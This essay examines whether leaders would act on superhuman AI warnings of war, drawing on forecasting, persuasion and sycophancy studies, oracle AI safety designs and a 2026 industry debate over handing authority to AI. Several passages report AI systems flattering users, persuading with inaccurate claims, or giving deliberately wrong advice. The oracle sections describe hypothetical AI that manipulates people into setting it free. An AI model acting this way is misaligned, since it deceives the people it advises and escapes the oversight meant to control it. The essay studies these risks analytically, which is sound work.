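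By late 2025, AI systems could forecast about as well as the best people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for evidence, makes several forecasts and combines them. On a standard set of forecasting questions, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. It was less accurate than the prices in busy prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

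Forecasters seem to benefit from AI help. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Some had an assistant designed to forecast well. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a group with a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts. Because both groups improved by about the same amount, the gains do not show that people could tell good advice from bad. Talking the question through may have helped them whatever the assistant said.

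Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested bad advice more directly in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They asked 15 people to complete computer security tasks with a chatbot secretly set up to give wrong answers to some of them. Whether people trusted it depended on how familiar they were with the task and how confident they were in their own judgment. Fifteen people are too few to show how common the problem is. But the pattern is a problem for superhuman advice, because confident experts may reject correct advice and people who don't know the subject well may accept mistakes.

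In most of these experiments, people saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game that also tests whether people will seek it out. In one part, players receive the AI's advice only if they enter a code within a time limit. This is closer to how governments work, since a leader can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Similarly, nobody invited Zvi Zamir to Golda Meir's meeting three days before the Yom Kippur War.

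### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

One way around the problem of trust would be to teach people enough of what the AI knows to see for themselves why it is right. Chess is a good place to try this because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not already have, and to teach them to four top grandmasters.

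The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished its chosen lines of play from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. For each pattern they kept, they collected positions where it mattered. The grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

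This is good evidence that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge. But the study had only four players, so it's hard to know how much of their improvement came from the new ideas and how much from practice. Schut and colleagues also chose ideas they already knew a weaker program could learn, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. And learning a few of its ideas doesn't enable a grandmaster to check every move it recommends.

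The lessons also depended on advantages that a leader facing a possible war would not have. AlphaZero could supply many examples of the same idea, and the players could compare their moves with its solutions straight away. They also had every reason to believe that it played better than they did. An AI adviser on foreign armies might have learned to recognise a sign of a coming attack that no human analyst knows about. But history contains few surprise attacks that it could use as examples to teach a leader that sign, and they differ from one another far more than chess positions do.

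### A surprising answer that anyone could check

In November 2026, AI gave mathematicians a surprising answer about how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The mathematicians could check the answer themselves. The usual method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the resulting grid contains n² numbers.

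Many experts expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that their opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. If the exponent were 2, doubling the number of rows and columns in very large matrices would take about 4 times as much work. With an exponent of 9/4, even the best method takes about 4.8 times as much.

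The first half of the proof shows that a method with exponent 9/4 exists. OpenAI published this half in early October, and Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of it. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka also wrote an explanation for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), which includes an explicit algorithm. These experts learned the result much as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas, by working through it until they could do it themselves.

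The second half shows that no faster method is possible. It is much harder to follow, runs to 111 pages, and relies on other new papers. If a faster method existed, it could be used to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than another proof shows it can be.

Mathematicians could accept the answer without understanding every step of the proof, because OpenAI also wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A sceptical reader still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, but Maier found that statement short and readable. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (2026) reports that an outside site, Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the whole proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it.

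This lets someone accept a very surprising result without trusting whoever produced it. Suppose a mathematician thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the exponent was 9/4, and that the checker would accept a false proof one time in a million. If the proof passed, the mathematician should be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the result. The invented spy's report from earlier, which was 10 times as likely if an attack was coming, would have raised the same 1 per cent to only about 9 per cent.

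The check also mattered because OpenAI had made mistakes. In October it withdrew three papers on another branch of mathematics after someone found a sign error. None of them had been checked in Lean. Given that record, a reader might reasonably have doubted the new proof too, but the record hardly matters once a proof checker has verified the proof.

Nobody can check a forecast of war this way. The exponent follows from definitions that everyone accepts, but the presence of tanks on a border doesn't logically imply that they will cross it. Even a perfect adviser could say only that an attack is likely. The enemy may also have planted some of the evidence to mislead. A proof stays true whatever anyone does, but an enemy leader can still cancel an attack, as Sadat did in the spring of 1973.

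The only direct way to test a forecast of war is to wait, but waiting uses up the time that leaders could have spent preparing. Mobilising spoils the test, because it may deter the attack and make an accurate warning look false.

People can still check parts of the reasoning. They can confirm from satellite photographs that the tanks are there, trace whether two reports came from the same person, and go over the arithmetic. Such checks would have exposed some of the errors in the historical cases, such as treating the Egyptian and Syrian build-ups as separate coincidences. But people in those cases usually disagreed about what the enemy intended, which is the hardest part to check.

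### Flattery and persuasion

An AI adviser could also fail by telling users what they want to hear, as Golikov did with Stalin. People who train chatbots often reward answers that users rate highly, and users tend to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they approved of what users had done about 50 per cent more often than other people did. This happened even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering AI again.

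A leader can learn almost nothing from a flattering adviser's agreement, but can learn more from its disagreement than from that of an adviser who doesn't flatter. As an invented example, suppose an AI agrees with a leader 90 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 60 per cent of the time when the leader is wrong. A leader who is 50 per cent sure of a plan should become only 60 per cent sure if the AI agrees, but should drop to 20 per cent if it disagrees. Leaders who are used to hearing that they are right may instead dismiss a rare objection as a malfunction.

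AI can also change firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is probably the most hopeful result for anyone who wants an AI to correct a leader's mistaken assumptions, since these people had often heard the evidence before and resisted it.

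AI can also persuade people of things that are false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue about political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. So a leader who finds an AI's case for war or peace convincing has learned more about how well it argues than about whether it is right.

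### From experiments to a head of government

None of these experiments reproduces the position of a leader who may have hours to decide whether to mobilise. Most participants were students, online workers or members of the public, and a mistake cost them a few dollars at most. Horowitz and Kahn chose to study aircraft identification partly because fairly junior soldiers do it, not "elites working in the White House". They also note that earlier research found that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise.

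The experiments also leave out most of the politics. No participant had spent years defending a policy that the AI's advice would discredit, or had an intelligence chief in the room who disagreed with the AI. No foreign government was trying to mislead both the AI and the person using it.

The exact figures probably carry over least well. People gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 45 per cent when guessing how heavy a stranger was, but there is no reason to expect the same figure when leaders are judging whether a neighbour will invade. The figures may also be out of date. Zehnle and colleagues found that attitudes to AI are changing quickly, and many of the studies tested simple formulas or chatbots much weaker than those of late 2026.

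The tendency to trust one's own judgment too much is more likely to carry over. Studies have found it with advice from people as well as machines, and the national security professionals showed it more strongly than the public did. Heads of government usually have long records of political success and are surrounded by people who defer to them, so there is little reason to expect them to be less prone to it. The loss of trust after a visible mistake probably carries over too, since it resembles what happened to David Elazar after the false alarm of May 1973.

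Researchers could get closer to the real situation with a war game in which experienced officials receive an AI's warning that contradicts their own intelligence service. The officials would have to decide whether to act without knowing whether the warning was true. Some warnings would need to be false, or the officials could do well simply by obeying the AI. Even then, the officials would know that nobody would die if they chose wrongly.

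## What the history predicts for superhuman advice

AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. The history of surprise attacks suggests an argument about how much an oracle would help a government:

1. An oracle gives its owner a decisive advantage only if the owner acts on its answers.
2. Its most valuable answers will often contradict expert opinion, because answers that experts already accept change little.
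3. Leaders have often refused answers like that when they were true.
4. So a superhuman oracle may help its owner much less than the quality of its answers would suggest.

Most of the famous cases are failures, and nobody has counted how often leaders accepted surprising advice that turned out to be right. The history therefore supports "often" in the third step, but not "usually".

### What others have said about oracles

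Most writers on oracles have worried that people would listen too much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that someone might misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended, according to *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the book. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar worry in January 2026. As Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026) reports, he wrote that powerful AI could advise governments on diplomacy and military planning, and that autocrats might use the advice to take away their citizens' freedom permanently.

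Both worries assume that the owner would follow the advice. That is plausible for an autocrat who asks how to stay in power, since he wants the answer, whereas Stalin refused news he did not want.

The first step of the argument is that a user who can block an oracle's bad advice can also block its good advice. This almost follows from the definition of an oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) also use in *Thinking inside the box*. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that safety researchers like oracles because they can affect the world only through their users, who can block bad advice.

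The same paper expresses doubt that users would block much. It describes a hypothetical oracle that guesses each person's weaknesses and finds the arguments that will persuade them to set it free. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) likewise argues that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate people through their answers, and that very intelligent ones might succeed. If so, the third step may not carry over to AI, because the advisers whom leaders refused had only human powers of persuasion.

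Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, come closer to the problem of true advice that sounds wrong. They propose an experiment in which a chess player gets advice from a program far stronger than any human, without knowing whether the program is friendly or trying to make the player lose. The best moves in chess sometimes look weird even to good players, so a friendly program might have to hold back some of its best advice to be believed.

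*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that good advice can also fail to help because the enemy knows about the adviser. In one example, an attacker can't tell whether a defender is strong or weak and settles for a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. The defender then gets an AI that knows the truth and will publish proof of it whenever that helps the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and the payoff rises to 3. If the defender is weak, the AI publishes nothing, so the attacker infers the weakness and launches a major attack, and the payoff falls to −10. The two cases are equally likely, so the defender's average payoff drops from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI was honest and on the defender's side.

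The example works only if the attacker knows about the AI and nobody can commit it to silence beforehand. A government could often keep the AI secret and make that commitment. Still, the example shows that acting on an oracle's answers is not always enough to benefit from them.

### Five predictions that could fail

If leaders treat an AI as they treated spies and analysts, they should refuse its true warnings more often under five conditions.

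| Condition | Case that suggests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar explanation also fits | AMAN took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise | Officials accept the warning as often when there is an exercise to explain the troops as when there isn't |
| Earlier alarms proved false | Elazar lost credibility after May 1973 | False alarms reduce trust no more than they should |
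| Acting is costly at once | Israel put off calling up its reserves | Officials judge an attack equally likely whatever the response would cost |
| A gatekeeper summarises the advice | Zeira in 1973 and Willoughby in 1950 | Officials who read the AI's own warning refuse it as often as those who get a summary |
| The leader expects a later chance to decide | Stalin waited for an ultimatum | The prospect of a later warning makes no difference |

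Researchers could test these in war games by changing one condition at a time. They would have to ask the officials both how likely an attack is and what they would do about it. If officials who face an expensive mobilisation rate the attack as less likely than other officials do, they are letting the cost affect their beliefs.

The researchers would need to take similar care with false alarms, because some of them should make a sensible official trust an adviser less. They could tell the officials how often the AI is right and wrong, calculate how far the officials' trust should fall, and see whether it falls further.

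The prediction about gatekeepers is probably the most likely to fail. A leader could question an AI directly, as Nimitz questioned his codebreakers, without going through an intelligence chief. But no leader has time to read everything behind a superhuman judgment, so the AI would have to summarize it too. Grace describes a limit of such summaries in a related case, where an AI describes what it is about to do and asks for approval. The AI can highlight only the details it expects the person to care about. If it is wrong about what matters to them, the summary will leave out the details they most needed to see. Removing the human gatekeeper might therefore make little difference.

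Leaders may be more tempted to wait when they have an AI adviser, because they can always ask it again later. Stalin needed some other reason to think he would get another chance to decide.

### An adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time

An AI might review alarming claims, such as a report that a neighbour will attack this month. If it flags 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, it is 19 times as likely to flag a true claim as a false one. A leader who thought a claim only 1 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 99) should, after a flag, raise that estimate to about 16 per cent (odds of 19 to 99).

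Counting cases shows why this figure is right, even though it seems low for such a good adviser. About 100 of every 10,000 claims like this one are true.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| False claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The AI flags 590 claims, but only 95 of them are true. About five in six flags are false alarms because false claims far outnumber true ones.

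Overall, the AI is right about 95 per cent of the claims. An adviser that never flagged anything, like Zeira's blue parrot, would be right about 99 per cent of them but would miss every attack. A leader who chose advisers by how often they were right would therefore pick the one that never gave a warning.

At a 16 per cent chance of attack, the rule for the action threshold justifies any precaution that would avert a loss more than about six times its cost. Before the flag, the loss had to be 100 times the cost. But the mobilisation in the earlier example, which might itself start a war, had a threshold of about 18 per cent, so the leader should hold off on it and look for something less provocative.

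When an event is rare, whether a leader believes a warning should depend mostly on how seldom the adviser raises false alarms, so a cleverer AI would not necessarily be more convincing. If the AI flagged every true claim instead of 95 per cent of them, a flag would raise the leader's estimate only to about 17 per cent. If it still flagged 95 per cent of true claims but only one false claim in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the estimate would rise to about 91 per cent.

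The leader could also ask a second AI. If it was as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, a second flag would raise the probability to about 78 per cent. But two systems that learned from much the same text and read the same intelligence reports might make the same mistakes, as Israel's agencies did in 2023. In the worst case, the probability would stay at 16 per cent.

### How an AI differs from a spy

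A spy might send a few dozen reports in a career, and a leader has little to judge them by. An AI could answer thousands of questions a year whose correct answers soon become known, so it could build a long record that anyone could check. This is probably the best reason to expect leaders to treat an AI differently from a spy.

The AI's track record would be least useful for judging its warnings of attack, which is where a leader would need it most. The leader could soon learn from quiet months how often the AI raises false alarms, but could learn how many attacks it catches only from real attacks, which are rare. A system that catches only half of all attacks would still predict three in a row one time in eight. Testing the AI on past wars wouldn't settle the matter either if its training data included how those wars ended. Skill at predicting elections or prices also wouldn't prove that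 it can tell a bluff from an invasion.

The record would also have an old flaw, since a warning can prevent the attack it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a system that predicts a share price. People trade on the prediction, and their trades may make it wrong. A forecast can also cause what it predicts, as when a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt and investors pull out. A prediction of war could do the same if the country that heard it mobilised and frightened its neighbour into attacking.

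Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a design called a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. One way to build it is to hide some of its answers and reward it only for the accuracy of those. It gets no reward for answers people read, so it gains nothing by using them to influence events.

A counterfactual oracle would suit warnings of war quite well, because it would tell a leader what he or she most wants to know, whether the enemy will attack if nobody responds to the warning. If the leader mobilised and no attack came, that would not count against the oracle. But to build up the oracle's track record, the government would sometimes have to let a month pass without looking at the answer, and the enemy might attack in that month.

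An AI could also tailor its argument to the listener in a way no junior officer could. It could have shown Zeira why an exercise was a poor explanation for the build-up, answered his objections for as long as he liked, and used examples he respected.

A leader should be wary of an adviser that is very good at persuading. Miller and colleagues note that a hostile oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can say anything that a friendly one can. If both could produce an equally moving speech, the leader couldn't tell from the speech which one was speaking. The leader also can't assume that a machine has no aims of its own. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think.

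Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can send. An oracle restricted to "yes" or "no" would be much less able to manipulate anyone, but it also couldn't explain its answers. In 2022, European governments wanted more evidence than Washington would give them, and a leader who heard only "yes" from a machine would have the same complaint. Miller and colleagues suggest letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the player. That might help if a false argument is usually easier to expose than to defend, but Betts warned that debate can strengthen wrong arguments too.

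An AI could get around some of this by suggesting precautions that need few resources, without insisting that the leader believe the warning. Dayan sent tanks to the Golan in 1973 while still thinking war unlikely, and they may have saved the army there. A planning system could search thousands of measures for those that need the fewest resources, are hidden from the enemy and would help most if the attack came. The leader could check what each one requires and how visible it is without deciding what the enemy intends. This seems to me the most useful thing such an adviser could do.

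Even small precautions become a burden if the AI proposes twenty a month, and subordinates may not carry them out, as Halevi found on the night before the Hamas attack. A hostile system could also recommend a harmful measure that looked harmless.

The last difference is competition. If some governments and companies follow good AI advice and others refuse it, those that follow it may outcompete the rest, and refusal would become rarer without anyone changing their mind. Grace suggests that AI systems that must wait for human approval may be too slow to compete with those that don't. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), thinks that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it.

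Competition works best on decisions that come up often and have quick results. A company facing competitors would learn within months to follow an AI's advice on prices. Competition works less well for warnings of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance each year, about 90 per cent of the firms or governments that ignore the warning will get through ten years unharmed. They will also have saved the cost of the precautions, so for a while they may do better than the ones that listened.

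### Following advice too readily

Leaders in these cases also believed claims they should have doubted. Israeli ministers accepted Zeira's estimate that war was unlikely in 1973, and the American and British governments went to war in Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. The bad advice they accepted mostly reassured them or supported what they already wanted to do. So the history predicts that leaders will often reject an AI's alarming answers and trust its comforting ones too much. A war game could test this by comparing how often officials accept false reassurance with how often they accept true warnings.

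Comforting answers are dangerous because they are usually right. If the AI in the example does not flag a claim, the leader should lower the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. After years of such answers, an army might stop keeping anything ready for an attack the AI had not predicted. An enemy who learned how to keep the AI from raising a flag would catch the army unprepared, as Israel was when it relied on listening devices that were switched off.

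A desperate leader may follow advice blindly even when he distrusts the source. Miller and colleagues explain why with a game in which a prize lies behind one of several doors and only an oracle knows which. A player who guesses among ten doors has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the oracle is friendly, following its advice doubles the player's chances, even though it is probably lying. They add that a chess player who is about to lose would reason the same way. This reasoning works in a game because nothing is worse than losing, but a government that is losing a war can usually still make things worse.

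Dependence could also develop more slowly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Officials could then still reject an AI's advice, but they would have no good way to tell which advice to reject.

### The dispute of November 2026

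In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began arguing in public about whether humans should let AI systems make decisions as well as give advice. In October Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will end up running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people accept this future because they think it is inevitable rather than good. Ball conceded that he might have to reconsider if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people.

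In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people would want AI to take over life-and-death decisions, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

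Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

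People still disagree about how much to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, but also argues that none of the companies has a good alternative to handing over control. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

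Supporters of giving AI more authority often start from self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about driving, because cars make so many journeys that a few years of crash figures can settle which is safer, and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. The argument is weaker for deciding whether to mobilise an army, because wars are too rare for reliable statistics and people disagree about which risks are worth running to avoid one.

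Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but military advice doesn't fit clearly into either category. Suppose only the president can legally order a mobilisation, but the president always approves what the AI recommends. The president still formally governs, but the AI has in effect made the decision. Altman and Wang want to keep humans in charge, but that also doesn't settle how often those humans should follow advice they can't check.

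A government could partly avoid the choice by deciding in advance what an AI's warning would trigger. A warning might automatically unlock ammunition, wake senior officers and disperse aircraft, while anything the enemy could mistake for an attack would still need a human order. Elected leaders would write these rules and could change them, but the official on duty could not ignore a warning. The enemy might try to trigger false warnings to wear the army out, so the automatic steps would have to be ones the army could repeat many times.
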